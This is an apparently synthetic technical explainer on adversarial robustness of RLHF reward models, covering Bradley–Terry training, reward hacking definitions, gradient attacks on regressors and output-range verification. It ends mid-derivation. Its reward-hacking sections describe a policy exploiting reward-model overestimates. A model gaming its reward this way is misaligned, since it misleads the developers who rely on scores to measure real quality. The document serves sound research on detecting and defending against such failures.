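# Adversarial robustness of reward models as regressors

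## How a reward model produces a score and how a policy uses it

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, a score meant to track how good the response is. Developers of language models use these scores for tasks where no program can check the answer, such as writing a readable summary or giving useful advice. They collect human judgements on a limited set of responses, train the reward model to reproduce those judgements, and then use it to grade the much larger number of responses that a language model generates during training. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as one component of post-training, the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant.

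The policy is the language model being trained. Training raises the scores that the reward model gives the policy's responses, but the score is only a proxy for a quality that nobody can measure directly at the scale training requires. Errors in the score are unusually important because training favours whatever the reward model scores highly, including what it scores highly by mistake.

Research on adversarial robustness studies how models behave when some process searches for inputs that make their output wrong. Much of that research concerns classifiers, which output a category. A reward model is a regressor, which outputs a continuous number, and under attack it typically fails by giving a text too high a score.

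### A language model with a different last layer

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and computes a hidden state for each one, a long vector of numbers that encodes the text up to that point. Its last layer converts the hidden state into probabilities for the next token. To make a reward model, developers usually remove that layer and attach a linear head, which takes the hidden state h at the last token of the response and computes

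r = w · h + b

Here w is a vector of learned weights, the same length as h, and b is a single learned number, the bias. The head multiplies each entry of h by the matching entry of w, sums the products and adds b. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to language models, used a head of this form on the model's final embedding. OpenAI kept the design for InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Lambert still describes this design as the most common architecture.

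The score depends on how far h lies along the direction w. A response can score higher because it is better or because it contains something else that shifts h in that direction, and the same shift raises the score by the same amount in either case.

### Learning from comparisons

Annotators usually do not supply the scores themselves. They see two or more responses to the same prompt and state which they prefer. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked between four and nine responses at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links such choices to scores. It sets the probability that a person prefers response A to response B at

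P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose A scores 2.3 and B scores 1.2. The difference is 1.1, and σ(1.1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.1)) ≈ 0.75, so the model predicts that about three in four people will prefer A. A difference of zero gives 50 percent, and a difference of 3 gives about 95 percent.

Training adjusts the weights to make the observed choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). In the example, the loss is about 0.29 if the annotator chose A and 1.39 if the annotator chose B, so a surprising choice changes the weights more.

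InstructGPT's developers split their labelers into groups and trained reward models on data from some of the groups. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, these models predicted the choices of labelers in the training groups 72 percent of the time, and those of labelers in the held-out group 70 percent of the time. Labelers agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, so the models were nearly as accurate as the labels allow. But this accuracy is an average over typical responses, and optimisation moves the policy away from them.

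### What the loss leaves open

The Bradley–Terry loss contains scores only as differences between responses to one prompt. Take any function c(x) that depends on the prompt x alone, and replace r(x, y) by r(x, y) + c(x), where y is the response. For two responses to the same prompt,

[r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

so every predicted probability, and therefore the loss, stays exactly as it was. If the scores in the example were 102.3 and 101.2, the prediction would still be 75 percent. The training data cannot tell a model that gives scores near 2 on cooking questions and near 100 on legal ones from a model that keeps both near 2.

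Developers often remove part of this freedom. OpenAI set the bias of InstructGPT's reward model so that responses written by labelers had a mean score of 0, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* normalised scores to mean 0 and variance 1. Either step fixes one constant for the whole dataset but not the separate constants for each prompt.

Those constants can be large. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) examined six released reward models on HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated responses. Differences between prompts accounted for 34 to 64 percent of the variation in the models' scores, even though human ratings show almost no difference in average quality between prompts. Three of the six models had learned from ratings rather than pairs. A regression loss on ratings penalises a wrong constant because it compares each score with a target number, but this evidently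 does not guarantee correct constants on other data.

On the older HelpSteer dataset, where human ratings differ between prompts, the constants carried some information about quality, although pairwise training does nothing to enforce this. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted from each score the average score of twelve reference responses to the same prompt, which preserves every ranking within a prompt. They then kept the top-scoring 30 percent of all responses, and the average helpfulness of that set was 0.07 to 0.33 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 4, than when they selected by raw score. However, a cut-off on raw scores does not transfer well between datasets. For five of the six models, a cut-off that kept 30 percent of responses on one half of HelpSteer kept 46 to 60 percent on HelpSteer2. Any method that compares scores with one fixed level for all prompts has this problem.

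The loss also sets no upper limit on Δ, the chosen score minus the rejected one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that the weight of a pair in the training gradient is 1 − σ(Δ). This weight is 0.25 at Δ = 1.1, about 0.007 at Δ = 5, and about 0.00005 at Δ = 10. The push towards a larger Δ weakens but never reaches zero, so if all annotators agree on a pair, no finite Δ minimises the loss.

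Disagreement among annotators limits how far apart training pushes two scores. When three annotators in four prefer response A, the loss is lowest when A scores log 3, or about 1.1, above the other response, and it rises if the gap widens further. Training time also limits the gap in practice, since developers most often make a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting, according to Lambert. Neither limit applies to a response unlike anything in the comparisons. A loss on ratings from 0 to 4 would at least penalise a score of 9 on a training response, but a linear head trained that way can still score a new response above 4.

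### In what sense the model is a regressor

A pairwise reward model is trained as a classifier to predict which of two responses the annotator chose. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) describes reward modelling this way, as binary classification on score differences. However, the model learns a continuous quantity. A score difference is the logarithm of the odds that a person prefers one response to the other, so it has a definite unit. Adding a constant to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, but multiplying the scores changes them. Doubling the gap in the example would turn a 75 percent prediction into a 90 percent one.

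*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that the estimated reward converges to the true reward, up to an additive constant, as the number of annotated comparisons grows. In this sense, training a reward model on comparisons is regression on a quantity that nobody observes directly. The proof assumes that a true reward exists and that human choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and its error bound loosens for pairs where nearly everyone prefers the same response. The result also gives little assurance that the estimate is accurate for kinds of text the data doesn't cover.

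The reward model is trained on pairs of responses, but during policy training it scores each response individually. In most settings, policy training uses the size of that score as well as its rank. Because the reward model is a regressor, its errors vary in size, unlike a classifier's wrong labels, and their size affects what the policy learns.

### Three uses of the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n selection. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the highest-scoring response goes to the user or into a training set. This doesn't require changing the policy's weights. Only the order of the scores matters, so it makes no difference whether the top response leads by 0.1 or by 10.

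In RLHF proper, a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy's weights to maximise an objective with a penalty attached:

J = average of r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ reference)

The average is over prompts and the policy's own responses. The reference is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from the reference, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* already included such a penalty. To limit overoptimization, OpenAI applied one at every token when training InstructGPT. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, state the penalty as a limit instead, maximising the proxy reward without exceeding a given KL divergence. They note that true performance can level off or decline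 when the limit is raised past a certain point.

The policy that maximises this penalised objective gives each response its probability under the reference, multiplied by exp(r / β) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Adding a constant to all scores for one prompt doesn't change the policy, because the rescaling cancels it. Differences between scores do change the policy, and a smaller β magnifies their effect. If response A scores 1.1 points higher than response B, its odds against B are three times those under the reference when β = 1, and about 60,000 times when β = 0.1, even if the 1.1-point lead is an error.

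Many current systems compute the learning signal from groups of responses. The policy generates K responses to one prompt, and each response gets an advantage based on how its score compares with the others. In Dr.GRPO, the variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) that Ono and colleagues use, the advantage is the response's score minus the group's mean score. They show that for a small training step, and considering one response in isolation, the sign of the advantage determines whether that response becomes more or less likely. The size of the advantage determines how large the change is.

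If four responses score 2.3, 1.2, 0.4 and 0.1, their mean is 1.0 and their advantages are +1.3, +0.2, −0.6 and −0.9, so training reinforces the better two. If the reward model instead overrates the last response by 4 points, scoring it 4.1, the mean rises to 2.0 and the advantages become +0.3, −0.8, −1.6 and +2.1. The worst response now receives the strongest reinforcement, and the second response's advantage is negative even though its own score was correct. As in the other two uses, a constant added to every score for the prompt would cancel, but an error on a single response changes the advantage of every response in the group.

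### Reward hacking

Reward hacking, in the usual sense, means that the policy raises the proxy reward while true quality stalls or falls. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected reward of a policy π under two reward functions, one of them the proxy and the other the true reward. The pair is hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

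J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In words, there is some change of policy that one reward function counts as an improvement and the other as a deterioration.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms (1 against 0), although the owner prefers two clean rooms to one. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally and ignores the kitchen is not hackable, at least for a robot that follows a fixed plan, because no plan earns more proxy reward than another while being worth less to the owner.

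Simplified reward functions that cannot be hacked are rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set contains all policies, including those that choose actions at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. Language models generate text by random sampling, so a restriction to deterministic policies does not describe them. Useful unhackable proxies do exist for a finite set of policies, under a technical condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds to the original theorem.

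The theorem establishes that a harmful change of policy exists, but not that training will make that change or that the harm will be large. Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as conservative. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to practice, which starts from a base policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Optimisation then counts as reward hacking if it leaves the true reward below what the base policy achieved. For a learned reward model, the theorem rules out a proxy that is imperfect but still safe under unlimited optimisation. Experiments are still needed to measure how much damage a particular imperfection does under limited optimisation.

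### Why the policy resembles an attacker

An adversarial example is an input chosen by a search process to make a model's output wrong. Any definite claim about such inputs requires a threat model, which states what the attacker may change, by how much, and with what access to the model. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) provides one for reward models. In its editing attacks, the attacker takes a response that annotators rejected and changes characters, words or tokens for up to 512 rounds of search. The attack succeeds if the reward model scores the edited response higher than the one annotators chose. Some of the attacks need the reward model's internal parameters to propose edits, while others work from its scores.

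Tamber and colleagues also describe the policy in RLHF as an "adaptive adversary". The policy need not intend to deceive for this description to fit. It generates a batch of responses, a few of which contain something that the reward model overrates. Those responses tend to receive positive advantages, so the update makes them more likely. The next batch contains more responses like them, with some variation, and reinforcement is strongest for the variants that the reward model overrates most. Over thousands of updates, sampling and reinforcement amount to a search for high scores, and the search adapts because earlier scores have shaped the policy that generates each batch. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* draws the same distinction between failures caused by an outside adversary and failures caused by the optimiser itself, for agents that plan with an imperfect model of their environment.

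The threat model for a policy differs from that for an editing attack, with some constraints looser and others tighter. A policy can write an entirely new response, so it has no edit limit. The usual algorithms train it on the reward model's scores without access to the gradients, but they use a great many scores. But training can reinforce only responses that the policy generates. A string of nonsense tokens with a very high score therefore poses little danger in training if the policy would almost never produce it, and the KL penalty further discourages such text.

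An attacker looks for errors in the reward model, whereas policy training favours any response that scores highly, including one that is actually better. A reward model that fails under deliberate attack may therefore still work well enough for a moderate amount of training. Robustness to small edits may not be enough, however, because a policy can change the whole response.

### Where learned scores remain in use

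By 2026, learned scalar rewards were one of several options. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two alternatives to RLHF. Verifiable rewards come from deterministic checks, mostly in mathematics and coding, where a program can compare an answer with a known solution. Rubric rewards break response quality into explicit criteria. A language model assesses each criterion, and a formula combines the results into a single number.

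*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek used rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, it replaced conventional scalar reward models with a generative reward model, a language model that reasons in text before it judges. The policy itself filled that role. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a similar division, with a generative reward model that compares each response with a fixed reference and turns the result into a win rate. This reward cannot exceed 1, unlike a Bradley–Terry score, which has no upper bound.

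*GLM-5* (2026) keeps learned scalar models in a mixture with rules and generative graders. It describes the scalar models as giving low-variance signals and making training efficient but being more open to reward hacking, while generative graders resist hacking better but produce noisier rewards. Lambert, in a version of the book dated November 2026, adds that generative graders still tend to trail existing reward models on reward-model benchmarks. Scalar scores are also used outside reinforcement learning to choose which responses enter a training set, and there the undetermined constant for each prompt directly affects the choice.

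## Attacks on regression models

An attack on a classifier succeeds when it moves the input across a decision boundary, the surface where the predicted category changes. Perturbations too small to reach the boundary leave the category unchanged. A regressor has no such boundary. Almost any change to its input changes its output a little, so regression has no natural margin between a harmless change and a successful attack, as Balda, Behboodi and Mathar note in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (2018).

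A regression model's output should sometimes change when its input changes. A model that predicts the same price for every house, for example, is perfectly stable but useless. Nguyen and Raff (2018) observe in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization* that many defences for classifiers aim for zero change under small perturbations, which doesn't suit regression. A study of regression attacks therefore has to state whether success means causing an error of a certain size, producing a particular output, or moving the output in a particular direction.

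### Three definitions of success

Let f be the model, x its input, v the correct output and δ the perturbation that the attacker adds. The attacker has a budget e, the largest perturbation allowed. The most common formulation maximises the loss:

maximise (f(x + δ) − v)² subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ e

An attack on a regression model changes the size of its error but has no built-in cutoff for success, so researchers usually compare the mean squared error before and after the attack. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes* (2021) adds a threshold. It defines a model as robust at a point if the model's output varies by no more than a set amount over a whole neighbourhood of that point.

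Meng, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems*, fix the movement instead and look for the smallest perturbation that achieves it:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) − f(x) ≥ t

Each attempt now either reaches t or fails, which gives an attack success rate. The third formulation pushes the output one way as far as the budget allows:

maximise f(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ e

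*BiRQA* (Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova, 2026) uses it for models that score image quality, where an attacker wants only to raise the score.

An attack can succeed under one of these definitions and fail under another. Suppose the correct value is 0.8, the model predicts 0.5, and a perturbation raises the prediction to 0.7. With t = 0.2, the attack succeeds even though the error falls from 0.3 to 0.1. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (2023) describes the opposite case, in which the forecast stays far from the attacker's target but is still badly wrong. It therefore scores the loss of accuracy separately from the attacker's control over the forecast.

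### The linear case

For a linear model f(x) = w · x, a perturbation δ shifts the output by w · δ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this shift is at most ‖w‖‖δ‖, where both norms are Euclidean. When ‖δ‖ ≤ e, the largest possible shift is therefore exactly e‖w‖, which the attacker reaches by pointing δ in the same direction as w.

For a linear model with weights w = (2, 2, 1), which has norm 3, and a budget of e = 0.1, the perturbation that raises the output most is 0.1 × (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), or about (0.067, 0.067, 0.033). It raises the output by 0.133 + 0.133 + 0.033 ≈ 0.3.

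Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, prove that the worst squared error is

(|v − w · x| + e‖w‖)²

An attacker who maximises the loss shifts the output so as to increase the model's existing error. If the model underrates an input by 0.4 and the attack can shift the output by 0.3, this attacker pushes the output down and the error grows to 0.7. An attacker who gains only from a higher output pushes it up, and the error shrinks to 0.1.

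The result also depends on how the budget measures size. If the attacker may change every input by up to 0.1, the largest shift in the example is 0.1 × (2 + 2 + 1) = 0.5. This L∞ budget favours the attacker when a model has many inputs. Ribeiro and Schön illustrate this with a model that averages m weak signals, each with weight 1/√m. The Euclidean norm of the weights is 1 for any m, but their sum is √m. With 10,000 signals, the model's typical error is 0.01. Changing every signal by 0.01, which is less than its normal variation, shifts the output by 1, so a model that is accurate on ordinary inputs can still make large errors under attack.

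The last layer of a typical reward model is linear in its hidden state h, so the same formula limits how far the score can move for a given change in h. It doesn't limit the effect of a given change to the text, because the earlier layers determine how far that change moves h.

### From linear models to networks

A neural network behaves almost linearly over a small enough region:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x) · δ

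The gradient ∇f(x), which gives the rate at which the output changes with each input, takes the place of w. To raise the output within a Euclidean budget, the attacker moves the input along the gradient. Under an L∞ budget, the attacker changes every input by e, up or down according to the sign of its gradient component. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies the L∞ rule to the loss. According to *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026), the first attacks on forecasting models mostly took such methods from image classification and replaced the classification loss with squared error.

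The approximation gets worse as the perturbation grows, because the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes small steps, recomputing the gradient before each one and moving the input back within the budget whenever a step exceeds it.

The gradient of squared error is 2(f(x) − v)∇f(x), where v is the correct value, so it is zero when the prediction is exactly right. An attacker who doesn't know v and uses the model's own prediction instead always starts with a zero gradient. Balda and colleagues solve this by starting from a randomly perturbed input. A one-way attack, which maximises f itself, avoids the problem because the attacker can follow ∇f(x) from the start.

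### The smallest perturbation that reaches a target

The Carlini–Wagner attack, published in 2017, finds very small perturbations that make a classifier choose a given category. Meng and colleagues adapted it to regression by minimising

‖δ‖ + c · max{f(x) + t − f(x + δ), 0}

The second term measures how far the output still has to rise. Once the output has risen by t, that term is zero and the optimiser only shrinks the perturbation. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms, and the attack finds a suitable value by binary search. Meng and colleagues also built a faster attack that takes repeated gradient-sign steps on the second term alone.

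Both attacks were tested on models that predict drowsiness (15 drivers) or reaction time (17 people) from brain signals. The models were ridge regression, a linear method, and a small neural network with two hidden layers of 50 units. Both attacks achieved the target rise of t = 0.2 in the model's output in about 99 to 100 percent of attempts.

For the neural network predicting drowsiness in drivers it had not seen in training, the adapted Carlini–Wagner attack raised the mean output from 0.237 to 0.437 with an average perturbation of size 0.40. The gradient-sign attack overshot to 0.497 with a perturbation of size 1.34. Random noise of size 1.49 never succeeded and left the mean output unchanged. The linear case helps explain why noise was less effective than the attacks. In a linear model with d inputs and weights w, a random perturbation of size e typically shifts the output by only e‖w‖/√d,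 which is about a hundredth of the worst case when there are 10,000 inputs.

The near-perfect success rates overstate the damage. This network's root mean squared error was already 0.212 before the attack, slightly more than the target shift of 0.2, and the Carlini–Wagner attack increased it only to 0.275. Raising every output by 0.2 makes overestimates worse but corrects some underestimates.

Perturbations that Meng and colleagues designed for the neural network also shifted the outputs of the ridge regression model, and vice versa, though less strongly. An attacker without access to a model's parameters can therefore sometimes use a substitute model to develop an attack.

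### Models with many outputs

Balda and colleagues extended the linear analysis to models with many outputs, such as those that return an image. The gradient becomes a matrix J, the Jacobian, with one row per output, and the attacker looks for the δ that makes Jδ as long as possible. Under a Euclidean budget, the best δ points in the input direction that J stretches most, and the largest output shift is e times the factor by which J stretches it. If the attacker may change only one pixel, the best choice is the pixel whose column in J has the largest norm. With a single output, the Euclidean result reduces to the linear case above.

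The experiments covered autoencoders, which compress an image and reconstruct it, and a network that adds colour to grey images. Repeated gradient steps reduced the colouring network's output quality by more than 10 decibels, which means its mean squared error rose more than tenfold. The autoencoders held up better. One resisted changes to a single pixel, and its output became clearly worse only when the attack could alter 100 pixels, about a tenth of the image. These averages come from 20 images per dataset, so they show that the vulnerability exists but are weak evidence of how common it is.

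To a first approximation, the Euclidean attack works equally well with δ or −δ, because it measures only how far the output moves. But the two perturbations move the output in opposite directions, so only one of them helps someone who wants to raise a score.

### Training for numerical stability

Nguyen and Raff treated adversarial examples as a symptom of numerical instability, in which small input changes cause disproportionate output changes. During training, their defence samples 100 random points near each training example and penalises the model if its output changes too much between the example and those points.

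The training data determine how much change is acceptable. If the most similar house in the data sold for 2,000 dollars more, a change of up to 2,000 dollars carries no penalty. The distance to that nearest neighbour also limits how far away the random points can be.

Nguyen and Raff tested the defence on six prediction tasks, using networks with one hidden layer. The attacker knew the model and could change each normalised input by up to 0.1, in ten PGD steps of 0.025. The table gives the mean squared error on clean and attacked test data.

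| Task | No defence, clean | No defence, attacked | With defence, clean | With defence, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 14.7 | 48.9 | 14.8 | 25.0 |
| Murders per community | 1,840 | 2,010 | 252 | 287 |
| Position of a CT image in the body | 94.1 | 522 | 145 | 321 |
| Malware risk | 0.067 | 0.322 | 0.062 | 0.251 |
| Ship compressor wear | 0.00034 | 0.0173 | 0.00031 | 0.0118 |
| Ship turbine wear | 0.00014 | 0.0132 | 0.00016 | 0.0127 |

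The defence worked most clearly on house prices, where it halved the error under attack and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. It also helped on the CT images, but raised clean error by about half. The sevenfold improvement on the murder data comes mostly from a better fit, because it appears even without an attack. For the two ship components, the error under attack was still about 40 and 80 times the clean error with the defence, and the small gain for the turbine is well within the variation between training runs. An older defence, which penalises the gradient of the loss, did better on malware, with an error of 0.157 under attack.

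The defence's random sampling is a weakness because random noise rarely points in the directions that an attacker finds, as the brain-signal experiments showed. Nguyen and Raff acknowledge that their samples may not cover the region where adversarial examples lie. They also tuned the defence against the same attack they used to test it.

A model's Lipschitz constant K is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input, so a perturbation of size e can shift the output by at most Ke. For a linear model with weight vector w, K is ‖w‖ when perturbations are measured by Euclidean norm. A training penalty can encourage a low K around the training data, but it does not prove that K is low. Proving a bound requires other methods, such as randomized smoothing.

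### Newer attacks and a closer analogue

Recent work still uses gradient attacks but adds more realistic constraints. *INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) attacks a network that forecasts household electricity use from live data. The attack perturbs fewer than 10 percent of time steps, chosen by the width of the model's prediction interval. It causes up to 2.42 times as much error as an earlier attack that ignores the model's uncertainty.

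That figure doesn't compare attacked forecasts with clean ones, and part of the gain may come from the choice of time steps. The attack triggers when the interval is unusually wide. A wide interval normally indicates an uncertain forecast, although Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues describe it as high confidence. The comparison counts errors only at the attacked steps, where forecasts would probably be less accurate even without the attack.

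Image-quality models are a closer analogue to reward models, because they return a score meant to match human judgement. *Robustness as Architecture* (2025) describes a 2022 attack that uses a single noise pattern to raise the scores of images regardless of their content. Gushchin and colleagues cite earlier findings that training an image-restoration system to score well on a vulnerable quality model can make its images worse, which closely resembles reward hacking.

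Gushchin and colleagues measure robustness by rank correlation, which is 1 when the model orders images exactly as people do and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. Their undefended model scored 0.954 on clean images. When attacks could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range, the correlation fell to between 0.295 and 0.568, depending on the attack.

The defence doesn't require knowing the exact quality of a perturbed image. Half the images in each training batch stay clean and serve as anchors, and training penalises the model when an attacked image scores above the next-better anchor or below the next-worse one. The correlation under the same four attacks, none of which were used in training, rose to between 0.597 and 0.832, while the correlation on clean images fell only to 0.941. A theorem bounds the error on the images in a batch, given how well training has satisfied the ordering,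 but it doesn't certify the model against attacks on new images.

### What differs for a reward model

Policy training exploits a reward model's errors only when they make the score too high. An attack that maximises squared error may instead find inputs that the reward model badly underrates. Such errors can still harm training, but training does not push the policy towards them. An attack that looks only for overestimates is therefore the closest match to reward hacking.

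The effect of an upward error depends on the scores of other responses. A shift of 0.3 raises a predicted preference from 50 percent to 57 percent, but under best-of-n selection it changes the winner only if the leading response was less than 0.3 ahead. Comparing responses therefore creates something like a decision boundary at the score of the best competitor, while training based on advantages has no such threshold. In the editing attacks of Tamber and colleagues, the boundary is the score of the chosen response.

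Text is also discrete, so an attack can change a word only by replacing it with another, whereas it can change a pixel by 0.1. Token-level attacks can use the gradient to suggest replacements, but they must then check the actual score, because the gradient at a token's vector usually points towards a vector that represents no token. The budget for text must count something like edited words, and a low count doesn't guarantee a similar meaning, since inserting "not" can reverse a sentence. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* describes a related problem in forecasting, where the same measurement appears in several overlapping input windows. An attack that alters the measurement differently in each window could never occur in real data.

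*Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (2025) describes the standard setting, which assumes that the correct output stays the same while the input changes. Nguyen and Raff acknowledge that this is not strictly true even for small perturbations. The assumption can hold for large changes if the task fixes the correct output. In *A Little Fog for a Large Turn*, Machiraju and Balasubramanian (2020) generated fog in road images to mislead models that predict steering angles. The fog altered the whole image, but the road still required the same turn, so any large deviation in the predicted angle was an error. Training one of the models on foggy images reduced its average deviation from 1.81 to 0.17 radians.

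A rewritten response has no such fixed answer, because the rewrite may make it better or worse. If r is the reward model's score, q the true quality on the same scale, and A′ a rewrite of response A, the error that the rewrite adds is

[r(A′) − r(A)] − [q(A′) − q(A)]

If a rewrite raises the score by 2.0 and true quality q by 1.5, only 0.5 of the rise is error. If q instead falls by 0.5, the error is 2.5. Nobody can observe q directly, so researchers use human judgements or a gold reward in its place, and their error estimates are only as accurate as that substitute is on the rewritten text.

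## How high a score can go: computing a network's output range

Anyone with a reward model's weights can compute its score for any text and analyse how the score depends on the text. Output range analysis computes the lowest and highest values that a network returns over a stated set of inputs, and for a reward model the highest value matters most.

Let M be the network's highest output over a set of inputs S. An attack that finds an input with output a proves that M is at least a, but another input may score higher. A verifier proves that M is at most some value u, using an argument that covers every input in S, so M lies between a and u. Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017) require both kinds of bound in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*. Their interval must contain every output, and each end must lie within a small tolerance δ of the true extreme.

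"Output-range attack" has no settled meaning. Here it means a search for inputs with extreme outputs, which can raise the attained value a but never establish the upper bound u. Even "output range analysis" sometimes refers to search alone. *A Simple Algorithm for Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (Rojas, Espinoza and colleagues, 2026) uses it for simulated annealing, a random search that occasionally accepts a worse input to escape a local peak. The search needs only the network's outputs and converges to the true extremes, but a run that stops after finitely many steps gives only a value that the network reaches, and other inputs may produce more extreme outputs.

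If S contains every response of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, it has 10^5000 members. No computer could find the highest score by checking them all. Verifiers instead treat an input as a list of numbers and analyze whole regions of such lists at once.

### Interval propagation

The simplest verification method starts with the range of each input and computes a range for each neuron, layer by layer. Take a network with two inputs, both between −1 and 1, and the output

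y = relu(x₁ + x₂) + relu(x₁ − x₂), where relu(z) = max(z, 0)

Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2. After the relu, each term lies between 0 and 2, so interval propagation gives an upper limit of 4 for y.

The true maximum is 2, reached at (1, 0), for example. If both terms are positive, x₂ cancels and y = 2x₁, and if only one is positive, y equals that term; in either case y is at most 2. The limit of 4 is valid but loose, because reaching it would require x₂ to be 1 in the first term and −1 in the second. Interval propagation treats the two terms as independent, and in a deep network the resulting excess can grow from layer to layer.

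*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes the exact set of reachable outputs from an interval that merely contains it. Splitting the input ranges brings the interval closer to the exact set. Dividing the range of x₂ into halves lowers the upper limit to 3, and dividing it into quarters lowers the limit to 2.5. But dividing each of 20 inputs into quarters would create about a trillion regions to check.

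Another way to tighten the limit is to carry linear formulas through the network instead of plain numbers. For z between −2 and 2, relu(z) never exceeds z/2 + 1. Applying this to both terms gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The formulas keep enough of the link for x₂ to cancel. The verifier CROWN propagates linear bounds of this kind. Its successor, α,β-CROWN, also splits a problem into cases and bounds each one separately. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN won the annual neural network verification competition every year from 2021 to 2025.

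Le and Cao ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on ten small classifiers of handwritten digits that differed only in the random seed used for training. All were about 99.5 percent accurate. At one perturbation size, the verifier certified an average of 54 percent of test images, but the standard deviation between classifiers was 28.9 percentage points. A certificate for one trained model therefore gives little assurance about another, even one with the same design, training data and accuracy.

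### Exact search with on–off variables

A relu neuron with input s and output z is either on, with z = s, or off, with z = 0. Mixed-integer programming represents this choice by a variable t that must be 0 or 1, together with four linear constraints:

z ≥ s, z ≥ 0, z ≤ s + Ct, z ≤ C(1 − t)

C is a constant larger than any value that can arise. Setting t = 0 forces z = s, and setting t = 1 forces z = 0. These constraints describe the neuron exactly, so the method doesn't overestimate the output range as interval propagation does.

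Dutta and colleagues' tool, Sherlock, alternates between an attack and a proof. In the example above, it might start at (0.5, 0), where y = 1 and both neurons are on. The gradient there is (2, 0), and following it leads to (1, 0), where y = 2. With δ = 0.001, a mixed-integer solver then checks whether any input gives y ≥ 2.001. None of the four on–off combinations allows this, so Sherlock returns 2.001 as a proven upper limit. If the solver had found such an input, the gradient search would have resumed from that input. Each round raises the best value by at least δ, so the procedure always ends.

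The problem is difficult because the number of combinations doubles with every neuron. A solver can rule out many of them at once, but the worst-case time grows exponentially. With a limit of 20 minutes per network, Sherlock solved none of 100 random networks that had five layers of 50 neurons and half of all possible connections. It solved 99 of 100 when only 5 percent of the connections were present. A trained network with 1,500 neurons but only two inputs took just under ten minutes.

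Dutta and colleagues also analysed a digit classifier with 350 hidden neurons. They let a block of 50 pixels vary in an image of a 5 and proved that the score for "5" stayed between 9.62 and 13.4, while no other digit's score exceeded 5.71. The same kind of guarantee would be useful for a reward model, which also outputs a continuous score. But reward models are vastly larger, and attention, the operation that combines information from different tokens, does not consist of relu neurons.

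### Search with a Lipschitz constant

With a Lipschitz constant K, we can bound a network's output without encoding each neuron. The output at distance D from a point p is at most f(p) + KD, where f(p) is the output at p. In the example, the steepest slope is 2, the output at the centre of the square is 0, and the corners are √2 away. The output in the square therefore cannot exceed 2√2, or about 2.83.

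Further evaluations lower this limit. Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, start with a single varying input. Between two evaluated points p₁ < p₂, the highest output that K permits is

[f(p₁) + f(p₂)]/2 + K(p₂ − p₁)/2

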